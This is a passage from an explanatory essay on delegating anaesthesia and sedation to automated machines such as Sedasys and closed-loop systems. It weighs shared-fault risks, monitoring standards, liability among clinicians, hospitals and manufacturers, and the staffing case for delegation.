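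Lack of context is more dangerous during general anaesthesia. A physician called about low blood pressure has to distinguish among bleeding, an allergic reaction, too much anaesthetic and other causes that need different treatments. A closed-loop system may already have cut the propofol in response, so the BIS looks normal. The arriving physician has to ask what the surgeon has just done and how the readings have changed, which someone who had watched from the start would know.

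Reviewing the patients in advance would help, as the control tower did for about a third of its group. But spending three minutes on each of 60 colonoscopy patients would take three hours a day, much of the time that delegation was meant to save.

### Faults that affect several machines at once

Identical machines can fail together, but staffing plans usually assume that emergencies in different rooms are independent. Suppose each of four machines has a serious fault once in 1,000 hours. If the faults are independent, two or more machines will fail in the same hour about once in 167,000 hours. If a tenth of each machine's faults instead come from an error in shared software that stops all four, each machine is as reliable as before, but all four will fail together once in 10,000 hours, or about 17 times as often.

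Such shared causes are realistic. A wireless driver shut down Sedasys bedside units, and in TECTONICS a database malfunction destroyed the control tower's logs of reviews and alerts for 67 of 833 study days. The malfunction affected the records rather than the patients' monitors, but it shows how one fault in a central system can affect every room that relies on it.

If several machines stop at once, the effect on patients depends on what the drug is being used for. Colonoscopy patients become uncomfortable and wake up if four Sedasys pumps stop, but patients in surgery may wake while paralysed if the machines are closed-loop systems. A lone physician who needed three minutes to set each machine's pumps by hand would reach the last of the four patients after nine minutes, whereas four anaesthesia professionals could all take over at once.

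A hospital could reduce the risk by updating one machine at a time and keeping pumps that work without the central software. For general anaesthesia, it would also need someone in every room who could run the pumps.

### Who must be present, and who is liable

The American Society of Anesthesiologists' monitoring standards call for qualified anaesthesia personnel in the room throughout every general anaesthetic. A court may treat these standards as evidence of proper care, although they are not law. Medicare's conditions for medical direction also require a qualified person to do whatever the directing physician does not. A technician with a closed-loop machine would almost certainly satisfy neither requirement.

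The rules for sedation are more flexible. Jennifer Haliski, an FDA spokeswoman, told Ready that poor breathing, overly deep anaesthesia and unexpected waking all "require the presence of a trained clinician", but she did not specify what kind of training. For Sedasys, the agency required a specially trained nurse at the bedside and an anaesthesia professional on site. It also expected that later machines of the same type could use the same training course, so it evidently did not see Sedasys as a one-off exception.

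Splitting the work this way also complicates liability. Suppose the endoscopist orders an extra dose, the nurse gives it despite a warning on the screen, the patient stops breathing, and the on-call anaesthesiologist arrives late because of another patient. To win a negligence case in the United States, the injured patient generally has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the harm.

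The nurse might argue that the endoscopist ordered the dose, and the endoscopist might answer that monitoring was the nurse's only job. The anaesthesiologist had not agreed to the sedation and may never have met the patient, so a court might first have to decide whether he or she owed the patient any duty before being called. The hospital may have the weakest defence, because it decided how many rooms the anaesthesiologist covered. It would also struggle to claim that it didn't know about the need for immediate help, because the FDA expected Ethicon to write that need into its contract with each facility.

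The manufacturer would probably be harder to sue than the clinicians or the hospital. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims over the design or labelling of devices with the FDA's premarket approval, which Sedasys had. A patient could still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements, for example by making the machine differently from the approved design. The clinicians and the hospital may therefore bear much of the liability even when the machine's design contributed to the injury.

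A physician who supervises the machines remotely usually needs a licence where the patient is. A hospital using remote supervision would also have to decide who is responsible if the connection fails during an emergency.

### The case for delegation

The best argument for delegation is that anaesthesiologists are scarce and can do more good elsewhere. An anaesthesiologist who personally sedates 15 colonoscopy patients a day treats about 3,750 a year. In the worldwide series of propofol sedation without anaesthesia professionals, four patients died in 646,080 procedures. At that rate, a trained nurse and endoscopist who took over this work would lose one patient about every 43 years.

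The anaesthesiologist could instead join a colleague who covers four rooms of major surgery, so that each covers two. With two operations a day in each room, the four rooms treat 2,000 patients a year. If the difference that Burns and colleagues found between high and low staffing ratios is entirely causal, about 14 fewer of those patients would die or have a major complication each year. If only a tenth of it is causal, the reduction would still be more than one patient a year.

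One figure in this comparison counts only deaths, while the other counts both deaths and complications, and hospitals may not have reported every death after sedation. But the gap is so wide that it would remain even if either figure had large errors. The comparison applies only to healthy patients and to teams that can manage an airway, and it supports sedation by trained nurses with ordinary pumps as much as by nurses with Sedasys.

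Automated machines can monitor patients consistently. Sedasys would stop the infusion for apnoea as reliably in the last colonoscopy of the day as in the first. The meta-analysis that Eichhorn summarises found that closed-loop systems also keep the BIS closer to its target than clinicians do. In a randomised trial by Joosten and colleagues, published in Anesthesiology in 2020, automated control of the anaesthetic, pain relief, fluids and ventilation outperformed manual control. With such systems, a clinician who stays in the room could spend less time adjusting pumps and more time watching the patient and the surgery.

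Anaesthesia professionals disagree about how far to delegate. After Sedasys was approved, the American Association of Nurse Anesthetists said hands-on care from a nurse anaesthetist or anaesthesiologist was the safest option for any patient receiving propofol, according to the River Cities' Reader. The association's members stood to lose work to the machine. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2024) advises hospitals to match anaesthesia staffing to the patient's risk, the complexity of the procedure and the staff available. It also recommends special training for nurses and physicians who provide moderate sedation in endoscopy, radiology and pain clinics.

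The nurse anaesthetists may be right that their presence is safest for each patient, but it probably adds very little safety for a healthy person having a colonoscopy. A hospital with too few anaesthesia professionals can provide that presence only by taking a professional away from another patient.
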